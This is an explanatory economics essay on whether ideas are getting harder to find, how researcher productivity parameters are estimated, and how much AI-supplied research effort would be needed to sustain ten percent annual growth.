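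Past experience gives this idea some support. Jones and Tonetti find that machines have improved faster than people over about 70 years in American business as a whole, so machine quality has kept growing for much longer than one generation's schooling. But those machines mostly produced goods and services, and a growing number of human researchers were improving them. Better AI also has to come from research, and it may become harder to find, like anything else.

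Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research could accelerate growth if the work is highly parallelisable, meaning that very many machines can usefully do it at once. In the model, this corresponds to a high λ. For AI, λ might not be high, because a million copies of the same system might try many of the same ideas, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

### Why the rule applies to the world

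Single countries are a poor test of the rule because they can use ideas from elsewhere. Many of the countries with the fastest population growth are in Africa and have had some of the slowest income growth, but they also differ from richer countries in schooling, laws and institutions.

A proper test would compare societies that never exchanged ideas. Jones describes the closest thing to one, from work by Michael Kremer. When the last ice age ended about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut off five regions from one another. All five probably had similar, simple technology then. By 1500, the region made up of Europe, Asia and Africa, which had by far the most people, also had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with cities and farming, followed by Australia. Technology in Tasmania had barely changed, and on Flinders Island, which had probably started with fewer than 500 people,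 the population had died out.

The ranking by technology matches the ranking by population exactly, as the theory predicts. But there are only five regions, and they also differed in climate, plants and animals. The comparison supports the claim that more people eventually produce more ideas, but we can't use it to estimate γ.

At the modern frontier, R is the world's research effort. If a country with a tenth of that effort doubled its own, the world total would rise by only 10 percent. With γ at one third, that would eventually make people about 3 percent richer, in that country and everywhere else that could use the ideas. Machine researchers would count in the same way, so their effect on growth would depend on how much they added to the world total.

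## How quickly ideas get harder to find: the measurements

How fast research effort must grow to sustain a given rate of economic growth depends on γ. If γ is one third, each percentage point of long-run growth requires research effort to grow by 3 percent a year. If γ is two thirds, 1.5 percent is enough. Economists estimate γ by comparing how fast research effort has grown with how fast technology has improved.

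Most of the debate concerns the measurements that Bloom, Jones and colleagues published in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They tested Romer's assumption that β is zero, both for the American economy as a whole and for particular technologies.

### How to measure research productivity

Bloom and colleagues divide the growth rate of some outcome, such as crop yields, by the amount of research aimed at improving it:

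research productivity = growth rate of the outcome / effective number of researchers

Suppose 1,000 researchers raise yields by 2 percent a year, and a generation later it takes 2,000 researchers to do the same. Research productivity has then halved, whereas in Romer's original model it would have stayed constant. In the semi-endogenous model with λ equal to 1, research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), so it falls as technology improves. We can therefore estimate β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which technology grows.

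The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the pay of skilled workers. In an example from Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, scientists' pay rises from $20,000 to $80,000 after inflation, and an industry's research budget rises from $20 million to $80 million. The budget could hire 1,000 scientists both before and after the rise, so research effort has not changed, although spending has quadrupled. The effective number differs from a headcount because part of the budget pays for equipment and materials.

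The estimate for the American economy compares TFP growth since the 1930s with research effort, measured as national investment in research, software and creative works. TFP growth held steady or declined while research effort rose rapidly, so research productivity halved about every 13 years. To keep TFP growing at the same rate, the country had to double its research effort that often. With λ set to 1, Jones puts β at about 3.

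### Working out β for computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) measures the research effort behind this doubling by adding up research spending at more than 35 companies. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, it counts only part of the spending, in proportion to the share of each company's patents that concerned semiconductors.

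Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, increasing roughly 3 million-fold. It grew by about 35 percent a year, and the rate hardly changed. Over the same period the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, or by about 6.7 percent a year.

Because the growth rate stayed the same, R and A^β must have risen by the same factor:

18 = 3,000,000^β

Taking logarithms gives β = 2.9/14.9, or about 0.19, which rounds to the published estimate of 0.2. Dividing one growth rate by the other, 6.7/35, also gives about 0.19.

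The 18-fold increase in research is weaker evidence that ideas are running out than it sounds, because chips improved enormously in return. With β at 0.19, each doubling of chip density requires only about 14 percent more research effort to maintain the pace. In the economy as a whole, where β is 3, each doubling of technology requires eight times as much research effort.

Chips can also improve in ways other than transistor density. Clancy cites Kressel, another contributor to the OECD's volume, who agrees that doubling density has become harder but thinks progress is still robust, because much research now goes into other qualities, such as energy efficiency.

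### Crops, medicines and companies

The same calculation gives very different values elsewhere. Jones reports estimates of around 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. The table's figures come from the appendix, where Bloom and colleagues repeated their analysis with two other ways of adjusting for pay. Where those two methods gave different values, the table shows both.

| Outcome | Period | β, if λ is 1 |
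|---|---|---|
| TFP of the US economy | 1930–2015 | 2.5–2.6 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 0.2 |
| TFP of US agriculture, counting US research | 1970–2007 | 1.5–1.6 |
| TFP of US agriculture, counting global research | 1980–2010 | 2.7–2.8 |
| Corn yields, counting seed research | 1969–2009 | 6.3–6.4 |
| Corn yields, adding research on crop protection | 1969–2009 | 3.7–3.8 |
| Cotton yields, counting seed research | 1969–2009 | 1.6–1.8 |
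| Cotton yields, adding research on crop protection | 1969–2009 | −1.8 to −1.7 |
| Sales of companies listed on the stock market | Three decades | 1.0 |
| Employment at listed companies | Three decades | 1.7 |

The crop estimates depend heavily on which research is included. Adding work on pests and weeds to work on seeds lowers β for corn from more than 6 to less than 4. For cotton it makes β negative, meaning that research became more productive as yields rose. Cotton is an exception, since ideas got harder to find in nearly every other case.

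In medicine, research productivity has fallen even when output is measured as a simple count rather than as percentage growth. Since 1970 the number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year has shown very little trend, while research effort has risen ninefold. Drugs approved per researcher fell by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, and by 2014 were down by a factor of five. Because a simple count treats minor and major drugs alike, the researchers also looked at particular diseases. According to Clancy, saving a year of life from these diseases has also taken more and more clinical trials and published papers.

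Other economists have found similar patterns elsewhere, so the general result that steady percentage growth takes rising research effort doesn't depend on American data or on Jones and his co-authors. Clancy cites one study of companies in China and Germany, and another of several countries and industries between 1996 and 2015, which found some exceptions.

The individual values of β are harder to use because they depend on the units used to measure progress. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't double anybody's income, so a β of 0.2 for chips doesn't mean that the whole economy could grow that easily if it did more research on chips. The estimate based on TFP is the relevant one for the economy's long-run growth rate.

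### What a steady record can't reveal

All these values of β assume that λ is 1, meaning that researchers never duplicate each other's work. The data can't confirm this, because steady growth in technology and research effort reveals only the ratio λ/β. A λ of 1 with a β of 3 and a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.5 both fit the American record, because both give a γ of one third, the value that Jones uses.

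The ratio is all we need to calculate the long-run growth rate, but how long a temporary surge lasts depends on β itself. Jones calculates that growth would take 14 years to fall halfway from 2 percent to a long-run rate of 1 percent if β is 3, 41 years if β is 1, and 203 years if β is 0.2. At a β of 1.5, the same formula gives about 27 years. So if AI caused a one-time jump in research effort, we couldn't tell from the past record whether the resulting surge would fade within about a decade or take a generation.

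To separate λ from β, economists would need periods when research effort changed abruptly, and good measurements of how technology changed afterward. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of the available methods, lists the usual obstacles: good data are scarce, the assumed equation may be wrong, and research and its results often rise together, which makes it hard to tell what caused what. As a result, estimates can be highly uncertain.

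### A higher estimate from German refugees

Another way to estimate γ is to study what happens when a population suddenly grows. After the Second World War, 8 million ethnic Germans had to leave Eastern Europe and settle in West Germany, which raised the country's population by almost 20 percent. *Market Size and Spatial Growth* (Peters, 2022) compares counties that received different numbers of refugees and uses the results to estimate a model of regional growth. Peters's summary of the study for Microeconomic Insights, *The Long-Run Impact of Immigration on Local and Aggregate Productivity*, concludes that the settlement raised income per person by 10 to 15 percent after 25 years.

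If 20 percent more people raise income by 10 percent, then 1.2^γ = 1.10 and γ is about 0.5. If they raise it by 15 percent, γ is about 0.8. Both values of γ are well above one third.

This is unusually direct evidence that a larger population can make people more productive, because the refugees did not arrive in response to higher incomes. It is a weaker guide to γ at the frontier, because new technology in the semi-endogenous model depends on the world's research effort, and moving people within Europe does not increase the world's population. Most of the gain probably came from local effects. Microeconomic Insights links the refugees to the growth of manufacturing in rural Germany. A larger workforce and market can attract factories that use existing technology, which raises local incomes without new ideas. However, some benefits may have taken longer than 25 years to appear, which would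 make the estimate too low.

### Whether economists are counting the right things

Official figures almost certainly miss some research, but this biases γ only if the share they miss changes over time. If they always missed half, the measured number of researchers would be too low but would still grow at the right rate. In Jones's accounting, new ideas added 1 percentage point a year to American growth while research effort grew by 3 percent a year. If true effort grew by only 2 percent, because some apparent growth came from relabelling work that firms had always done, γ would be 0.5. If true effort grew by 4 percent, because uncounted research grew faster than counted research, γ would be 0.25.

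Dividing spending by pay raises a similar issue, because it can make research effort appear to grow too fast. If the average graduate becomes less talented as more people go to college, graduates' pay rises more slowly than the pay of a researcher of constant quality. Bloom and colleagues tested this by assuming a gap of 1 percentage point a year between the two growth rates. This lowered β for the whole economy from about 3 to 2.5, raising γ from one third to 0.4. Counting researchers in the OECD, China and Russia instead of American spending left the fall in research productivity about the same or made it larger.

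The average quality of researchers may also have fallen as research expanded. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) show that if the people best suited to research enter it first, later recruits lower the average. This decline would look like ideas getting harder to find, but it would stop once the share of people in research stopped rising, and it would not occur among identical copies of an AI researcher.

On the output side, TFP reflects much besides technology. Clancy cites the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who attributes part of the American productivity slowdown since 2000 to people spending more on services and moving less often between regions. If such changes held TFP down while ideas improved as fast as before, the estimate of β is too high and that of γ too low. The error can also go the other way, since part of past TFP growth came from people moving into more suitable jobs.

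Timing is another weakness. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each period's productivity growth by the research done in that same period. A new crop variety can take many years to develop and spread, and later loses value. The criticism applies to most of the cases, but for semiconductor industry productivity Bloom and colleagues used research from five years earlier. The delay has little effect on estimates of γ if research effort grows steadily, because effort ten years ago was growing at the same rate as effort today. It matters much more for explaining a particular slowdown.

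Even a perfectly measured decline could have more than one cause. Each further improvement may be inherently harder, or institutions may have made researchers less effective. Clancy mentions companies doing less basic science, an ageing scientific workforce and pressure to write papers that get cited. A β that partly reflects these problems could fall if institutions improved, and might not be a good guide to research by machines.

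### The case that ideas are not getting harder to find

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Clancy gives the example of American corn between 1980 and 2008, when research effort was roughly constant and yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. That was annual growth of 1.5 percent when yields were about 100 bushels, but only 1 percent by the time they reached 150. The growth rate fell by a third as yields rose by half, which is what a β of 1 implies, and semi-endogenous theory needs only a β above zero. Many people would still say that ideas were no harder to find, because the same effort added the same number of bushels each year.

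The difference between steady absolute gains and steady percentage growth also matters for the newest large study, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which Goldschlag and Ozimek summarised. The researchers used patents as a more direct measure of ideas than productivity. They matched American patents to confidential census records of private firms from 1977 to 2021, and examined the step from research to patents separately from the step from patents to growth.

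In the first step, patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among listed companies, the group Bloom and colleagues studied, but that group's share of patents also fell, from 63 to 55 percent. Patents also became more responsive to spending. Spending 10 percent more on research got a firm about 2.6 percent more patents at the start of the period and 4.8 percent more by 2016. These figures resemble λ, but they leave out how one firm's research helps or duplicates another's, so we can't put them directly into the equation.

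In the second step, firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. But the growth that firms had in common, whatever their patents, slowed. Fort and colleagues suspect that ideas now spread less easily between firms, perhaps because large companies are better at keeping rivals from using them.

Patents are an imperfect count of ideas because many inventions are never patented. The researchers acknowledge that unpatented ideas could matter more for growth and be increasingly hard to find. But the steady link between patents and sales makes it less likely that patents have become trivial.

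Their results cast doubt on a β of 3, but they don't show that constant research effort would sustain constant growth. If each researcher produces a constant number of patents, β measured in patents is 1. Rising patents per dollar would put β somewhat below 1, but it would be zero only if patents per dollar rose much faster, in proportion to the stock of patents. γ could still be one third with β at 1, if a 1 percent larger stock of patents raises output by only a third of a percent.

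The study matters more for the size of γ. If slower diffusion had offset half a percentage point of growth a year, ideas would have contributed 1.5 points in Jones's accounting instead of 1, and γ would be 0.5. One third is a reasonable central value, and 0.5 is plausible. Values near 0.8 currently rest on regional evidence that probably reflects more than new ideas. However, if γ is higher only without obstacles to diffusion, the higher value would help little while those obstacles remain.

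### Whether new products keep research productive

The rival theory, in which a growing number of researchers spread over a growing number of products, explains the same record without a positive β. The estimates for corn and chips seem to contradict that theory, because improving even a single product took more and more research. Jones says testing the theory was one reason for collecting them.

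Philip Trammell, who co-wrote the review with Korinek, explains in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* why these measurements don't settle how quickly ideas get harder to find. Entrepreneurs may abandon a product once it becomes too hard to improve and replace it with one that has more room to improve, a point Philippe Aghion and others made in 2025. If so, corn and chips would be poor examples, because economists chose them for having lasted so long.

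The company data are a better test, because a company can switch to new products. Listed companies still needed more and more research to raise sales or employment by a given percentage. Medical research also moved from antibiotics to chemotherapy and gene therapy, but saving a year of life still became harder. Neither result is decisive. The best new products may come from new companies, and sales depend on much besides research. But both results make it less likely that new products fully offset the growing difficulty of improving old ones.

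Trammell also found that almost all of these models have a strange implication. If research per product determines how fast each product improves, putting the same researchers on half as many products would make each product improve faster, and halving the range again would speed up growth further. The models also assume that a large enough quantity of the old products can make up for a lack of variety, so they imply that society could have become almost unimaginably rich by making fewer kinds of goods. It seems unlikely that every country and company has missed such an opportunity.

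There are two ways to respond, and they lead to different predictions about automated research. One is to assume, as the economist Alwyn Young did in 1998, that adding researchers to a single product soon stops helping. In the extreme case, there is a maximum rate at which production of a given good can improve, however many machines work on the problem. Growth would keep rising once machines did all the work, because robots could build more robots and get better at building them, but the rise might be fairly slow.

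The other response is to accept that research has been extremely wasteful, because each entrepreneur needs a separate invention to profit from. Automated researchers that coordinated their work on a few products could then produce very fast growth, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago. Trammell finds this much less plausible. His best guess is that the growing difficulty of research explains most, but not all, of the long decline in progress per researcher.

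## How much faster research effort would have to grow

If ideas do get harder to find, ten percent growth can last only while research effort grows much faster than it has in the past. The figures below for ten percent growth show how much faster. They are calculated from Jones's equations and are not forecasts by Jones.

In the long run, income growth is proportional to growth in research effort. Before 2003, the number of researchers in the OECD grew by about 4 percent a year, while American income per person grew by about 2 percent. Income growth of 10 percent a year would be five times as fast, so research effort would also have to grow five times as fast, or by about 20 percent a year.

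The required growth in research effort depends on the starting figure. Bloom and colleagues found that American research effort had to double every 13 years to keep economic growth constant. That is an increase of 5.3 percent a year, and five times that is about 27 percent.

### Separating ideas from other sources of growth

Both calculations attribute all growth to research, but in Jones's accounting new ideas supplied only 1 of the 2 percentage points of growth, while research effort grew by 3 percent a year.

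Suppose the other sources keep adding 1 point. New ideas must then supply 9 of the 10 points. With γ at one third,

9 = 1/3 × growth of R

Research effort must therefore grow by 27 percent a year. The other sources of growth will eventually run out, and ideas would then have to supply all 10 points, which would require research effort to grow by 30 percent a year.

These rates compound continuously, as in Jones's equations. At 27 percent, research effort is 31 percent larger after one year and doubles every 2.6 years. After 1950, the number of researchers in five leading countries took about four decades to rise eightfold. At 27 percent, the same rise would take less than eight years.

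| γ | Past research growth that explains 1 point from ideas | Research growth needed if ideas supply 9 points | Time for research effort to double | Increase over ten years | Research growth needed if ideas supply all 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3% | 27% | 2.6 years | 15-fold | 30% |
| 1/2 | 2% | 18% | 3.9 years | 6-fold | 20% |
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 7.7 years | 2.5-fold | 10% |

The required growth rate of research effort falls as γ rises, but it is nine times the past rate in every row, on the assumption that ideas added 1 percentage point to growth before and must now add 9. A high γ makes the target look easier only because it implies that research effort grew slowly in the past. If γ were one quarter, research effort would have to grow by 36 percent a year.

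The bottom row is probably too optimistic. Jones mentions work by Costas Arkolakis, Sun Kyoung Lee and Michael Peters on European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920, which puts γ between 0.7 and 1.3. But like Peters's study of German refugees, it compares places within one country. Jones suggests that some of the measured gain may be activity that only moved between regions.

Korinek and colleagues use a γ of about 0.35 in a model where new ideas account for all long-run growth in output per worker. With that value, ten percent growth would require research input to grow by about 29 percent a year. This is close to Jones's figure but adds little independent support, because Jones co-wrote the paper and its γ comes from measurements by Bloom and colleagues.

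Smaller accelerations would also require research effort to grow much faster. With γ at one third, research effort would have to grow by 6 percent a year instead of 3 to raise income growth from 2 to 3 percent, and by 12 percent a year to raise it to 5 percent.

### Why a one-time increase fades

AI might raise research effort suddenly, for example if a new system could do the work of millions of scientists. Jones's equations show how quickly the resulting surge in growth would fade.

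Suppose λ is 1, β is 3, and ideas are improving by 1 percent a year while research effort grows by 3 percent. If research effort rose tenfold overnight and then kept growing by 3 percent a year, idea growth would also rise tenfold, to 10 percent a year, because λ is 1. With 1 percentage point from other sources, income would at first grow by 11 percent a year.

Jones's appendix helps explain what happens next. Solving the idea production function gives

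A^β = starting value of A^β + β × total research done since the start

where the total adds up R^λ over time. The growth rate of ideas therefore depends on how much new research adds to everything that researchers have already done.

With β at 3, the left-hand side is A³. If it starts at 100, research at the old level of effort adds about 3 a year, so A³ grows by 3 percent and A by 1 percent. After the tenfold jump, research adds about 30 a year, and A grows by 10 percent. A year later, A³ has reached about 130. Research now adds about 31 a year, but that is 24 percent of the new total, so A's growth has already fallen to 8 percent.

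Jones also gives a formula for the time it takes growth to move halfway to its long-run rate:

years = 1/(β × g\*) × ln((g₀ + g\*)/g₀)

Here g₀ is idea growth just after the jump, g\* is the long-run rate, and ln is the natural logarithm. In this example g₀ is 0.10 and g\* is 0.01, so

years = 1/(3 × 0.01) × ln(0.11/0.10) = 33.3 × 0.0953 = 3.2

The appendix equation gives the same figure. After 3.2 years, research effort has grown by another 10 percent, to 11 times its level before the jump, and A³ has doubled. Idea growth is therefore 11/2, or 5.5 percent, halfway between 10 and 1 percent.

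A tenfold rise in research effort speeds up growth only temporarily, but it permanently raises income, eventually multiplying it by 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. Much of that gain arrives slowly. The stock of ideas would be 49 percent larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been, 85 percent larger after 30, and twice as large only after about 50.

A much larger jump would not keep growth high for much longer, because it would use up the easier improvements sooner. If research effort rose a hundredfold, idea growth would start at 100 percent a year, and income would eventually be 4.6 times what it would have been without the jump. But ten years after the jump, idea growth would be only 3.8 percent, compared with 3.0 percent after a tenfold jump. As long as research effort goes back to growing by 3 percent a year, idea growth after a jump of any size would fall to 9 percent or less within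 four years and would be no higher than 3.9 percent after a decade.

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for AI, research input in 2030 is about 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. If it stayed 32 percent higher, the stock of ideas would eventually be 10 percent larger. In 2030, however, the stock is only 0.6 percent larger, because most of the additional research is recent and its effects take decades to build up.

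### How long sustained growth takes to work

Now suppose research effort starts at today's level, without a jump, and grows by 27 percent a year. Idea growth doesn't go straight to 9 percent. It starts at 1 percent and rises as research effort outpaces A³. The same formula gives the time needed to get halfway, to 5 percent:

years = 1/(3 × 0.09) × ln(0.10/0.01) = 3.7 × 2.3 = 8.5

By then research effort would be ten times today's level, and income would be growing 6 percent a year, including the one percentage point from other sources. Growth would take about 20 years to get close to 10 percent a year.

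For idea growth to rise from 1 to 9 percent a year immediately, research effort must first jump ninefold. It must then grow by 27 percent a year to keep idea growth at 9 percent. After ten years of that growth, research effort would be about 15 times its level after the jump, or about 134 times today's.

| | Tenfold jump, then 3% a year | No jump, 27% a year | Ninefold jump, then 27% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
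| Idea growth at the start | 10% | 1% | 9% |
| Idea growth after 5 years | 4.4% | 2.9% | 9% |
| Idea growth after 10 years | 3.0% | 5.9% | 9% |
| Idea growth after 20 years | 2.0% | 8.7% | 9% |
| Research effort after 10 years (today = 1) | 13.5 | 15 | 134 |
| Stock of ideas after 10 years (today = 1) | 1.65 | 1.36 | 2.46 |

After ten years, research effort is nearly the same on the first two paths. Ideas are more advanced on the first path, because the early jump means researchers have done more work in total, but its growth rate is falling while the second path's is still rising. The second path overtakes the first after 14 to 15 years.

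Observers could therefore easily misjudge which path the economy was on in the first few years. Two years of very fast growth could be a one-time jump that is about to fade, and growth of 3 or 4 percent could be the early stage of a path towards ten percent.

The slow start also matters for forecasts of the next decade or two. If research effort began growing by 27 percent a year today, as on the second path, income after 15 years would be about 2.25 times today's, roughly half of what growth of ten percent from the start would produce. Growth would average 5.4 percent a year, only a little above the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas call a more reasonable baseline for that period. They reach their figure by a different argument, about how slowly AI is likely to spread through the economy.

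People alone could not supply this much research for long. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, so 134 times today's effort would be the work of up to 1.3 billion. Holding idea growth at 9 percent for 30 years would take nearly 30,000 times today's effort, or the work of up to 300 billion researchers, about 40 times the world's population. Unless people became vastly better at research, machines would have to do almost all of it.

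### If researchers duplicate each other's work

These calculations assume that λ is 1. A λ of 0.5 and a β of 1.5 fit the historical record equally well. They also make γ one third, so research effort must still grow by 27 percent a year to keep idea growth at 9 percent, although the economy would reach that idea growth by a different path.

With λ at 0.5, the speed of improvement rises only with the square root of research effort, so raising that speed ninefold at once would take an 81-fold jump in effort. If research effort then grew by 27 percent a year for ten years, it would be about 1,200 times as large as today's.

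| | λ = 1, β = 3 | λ = 0.5, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Research growth that sustains 9% idea growth | 27% a year | 27% a year |
| Jump that gives 9% idea growth at once | 9-fold | 81-fold |
| Research effort after ten years at 9% (today = 1) | 134 | about 1,200 |
| Time to reach 5% idea growth without a jump | 8.5 years | 17 years |
| Idea growth just after a tenfold jump | 10% | 3.2% |
| Time for half of that increase to fade | 3.2 years | 18 years |
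| Lasting gain in income from a tenfold jump | 2.2-fold | 2.2-fold |

Without a jump, the wait doubles because β is half as large and the half-life formula divides by β. Research effort would also be a hundred times today's level, instead of ten times, when idea growth reached 5 percent.

A tenfold jump in research effort eventually makes people 2.2 times richer in both cases. If duplication is small, much of the gain comes in a short burst of growth as high as ten percent. If duplication is severe, growth never gets near ten percent but stays above its old rate for much longer. So a sudden increase in AI research could make people much richer without any year of ten percent growth, and past data can't rule that out.

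### What the calculation assumes

The equations hold λ and β constant, however far technology advances. In Jones's accounting, the stock of ideas has roughly doubled since 1950, while thirty years of idea growth at 9 percent would multiply it by 15. Nobody knows whether research would keep getting harder at the same rate over that range. Economists have also never observed anything close to an 81-fold jump in research effort, so duplication might be worse than usual if such a jump happened overnight.

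In these equations, new ideas also raise output immediately. If companies took years to adopt new ideas, a steady flow of them would eventually produce the same growth rate, but the first effects would come later than the table shows.

The calculation also simplifies by taking growth in research effort as given, when in practice a richer economy can afford more research. Korinek and colleagues include this link by assuming that the economy spends a share of GDP on research, which was about 3.5 percent in 2024. If income per person grew by ten percent a year and that share stayed the same, research spending would also grow by about ten percent a year, roughly a third of the 29 percent that their model requires. The share would have to grow by about 18 percent a year to provide the rest, and research would absorb all of GDP after about 18 years. Bigger budgets alone therefore couldn't sustain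 ten percent growth. A given amount of research would also have to become much cheaper relative to other goods. Their model leaves out how better technology improves the AI systems that do the research.

The equations treat research effort as a single quantity, so a tenfold increase means ten times as much of everything research needs, including experiments, equipment and good judgement about what to study. If AI multiplied only some of these, the number of machine researchers would overstate the rise in R. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones notes that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines can do the vast majority of such limiting tasks.

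## Whether AI could supply the extra research effort

With γ at one third, research effort would have to grow by about 27 percent a year to sustain ten percent growth. The amount of work AI systems can do has recently grown much faster, perhaps tenfold a year. But research also needs other inputs, so research effort would grow more slowly than AI labour.

### Counting AI researchers

The number of AI researchers that a developer can run depends on how much computation its chips can do and how much each copy of the AI uses:

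number of AI researchers = computation available for research / computation needed to do one person's work

Suppose the available chips can run 1,000 AI researchers. If total chip capacity rises 3.3-fold in a year, they can run 3,300. If better algorithms also cut the computation each AI researcher needs to a third, they can run 9,900, almost ten times as many as a year earlier.

The formula makes sense only if AI can do a researcher's whole job. A system that writes excellent code but can't choose a research question has no meaningful cost per researcher, however cheap it is to run, because it can't replace one.

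On Planned Obsolescence, Davidson used this kind of calculation to reach his guess of a more than hundredfold rise in the world's innovative effort. He assumed that a developer could use the chips that trained a model to run copies of it afterwards. By his estimate, the chips that trained GPT-4 could run about 300,000 tasks in parallel. He then imagined a "GPT-8" with 10,000 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training it would take 100 million times as much computation, because developers train larger models on more data, but running each copy would take only 10,000 times as much. The chips that trained it could therefore run 10,000 times as many tasks in parallel as GPT-4's, or about 3 billion.

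Davidson counts these as 9 billion workers on eight-hour days because machines can work around the clock. If 2 billion of them worked on innovation, they would outnumber the world's roughly 20 million research and development workers by 100 to one. He expects the true increase to be larger because each AI would also be more capable than the best human researchers.

The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has built such a model, and the number of copies assigned to research is an assumption. Training the model may also take more computing power than will be available. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, estimates that training runs could reach about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's before power supply and other limits stop them from growing. Davidson's GPT-8 would need a run 10,000 times larger still, so better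 algorithms would have to make up the difference.

### How fast the supply is growing

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth has slowed over that period. It estimates that the capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that pace, the total will eventually do the same, because older chips will become a small part of it. The total tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest yearly growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold.

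These figures count arithmetic operations, but AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, also need memory and fast connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a newer index that accounts for both, and it shows that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as much as raw computing capacity. Demand is also rising quickly, and Epoch AI thinks a shortage of computing capacity, especially for agents, is likely soon if current trends continue. Research would then compete with paying customers for chips.

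Efficiency gains are harder to measure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. One estimate is a threefold gain each year for pretraining, the first main stage of training. Two estimates for the whole training process are 3.5-fold and tenfold. Recent progress is difficult to estimate because the amount of computation used to train models released since 2024 is uncertain.

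Efficiency gains may also depend partly on growth in chips, although multiplying the two treats them as independent. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved by about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements may therefore help only when developers also use more computation, in which case slower growth in chips would slow efficiency gains too.

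The number of AI researchers depends on the cost of running a model, which can fall at a different rate from the cost of training one. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) when OpenAI released it in late 2022. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop, or roughly tenfold a year. Some of that drop may reflect cheaper chips or lower profit margins, so efficiency may have improved more slowly than prices fell.

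| | Estimated growth a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | Epoch AI |
| Computing capacity, latest year | 2.6-fold | Epoch AI |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6-fold | Epoch AI |
| Efficiency of training | 3-fold to 10-fold | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Efficiency of running models, judged by price | about 10-fold | MacAskill and Moorhouse |
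| Human research effort | about 4 percent | MacAskill and Moorhouse |

Multiplying the latest growth in chips by the lowest and highest estimates of growth in training efficiency gives 8-fold to 26-fold growth a year. Tenfold growth in AI labour is therefore a fairly cautious figure, if running costs fall about as fast as training costs.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a higher figure, 25-fold growth a year, which they get by multiplying a tenfold yearly gain in running efficiency by 2.5-fold growth in the chips available to run models. That is a rise of 2,400 percent, compared with 4 percent for human research effort, so they conclude that AI research effort is growing more than 500 times as fast. With the continuously compounding rates in Jones's equations, the figures are 322 and 3.9 percent, and the ratio is about 80. The gap is still huge, but much of the larger ratio comes from how they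 express the growth rates.

They then estimate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. Jones's equations give about 380-fold if λ is 1, β is 3 and ideas would otherwise improve by 1 percent a year. In either case, ideas would improve by an average of about 10 percent a year during that decade, which is close to the acceleration that ten percent income growth requires.

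In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for ten years after it matches human effort, an increase of about 10 million-fold. Even after allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they think a 10,000-fold increase would be enough, which is about a thousandth of that. The surplus depends on AI being able to do almost all the thinking that researchers do, and on there being useful work for so many AIs.

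### Why research effort grows more slowly than AI labour

If a company spends 10 percent of its research budget on AI and the rest on scientists and laboratories, having ten times as much AI labour would not give it ten times as much research, because it would have no more scientists or laboratories than before.

Cunningham and colleagues derive that, for this case, the growth rate of research effort is the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by each input's share of research spending. This assumes that the company spends its budget well, moving money between inputs such as AI and laboratories until one more dollar adds the same amount to research wherever it is spent. An input that accounts for 10 percent of spending then accounts for 10 percent of the gain from expanding all inputs together, so increasing that input by 1 percent raises research effort by 0.1 percent.

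For fast growth, the rule uses continuously compounding rates, and tenfold growth in a year is a continuous rate of 230 percent. Suppose AI labour grows at that rate, human research and everything that supports it grow by 3 percent, and AI's share of spending is 10.6 percent. Then

growth of R = 0.106 × 230% + 0.894 × 3% = 27%

So a share of about 11 percent would be enough. The table shows the growth in research effort for other shares and for slower and faster growth in AI labour.

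| AI's share of research spending | AI labour grows 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 25-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% |
| 10.6% | 14% | 27% | 37% |
| 25% | 30% | 60% | 83% |
| 50% | 56% | 117% | 162% |

At a share of 1 percent, AI labour adds little to research growth, even if it grows 25-fold every year. Raising the share from 5 to 25 percent adds much more than increasing AI labour's growth from tenfold to 25-fold a year.

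China and the United States together spend about $2 trillion a year on research, so AI's 11 percent share would have to be around $220 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. That figure covers far more than research for other industries. But Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year, so AI companies could plausibly supply $220 billion worth of AI labour within a few years if laboratories elsewhere had good reason to buy it.

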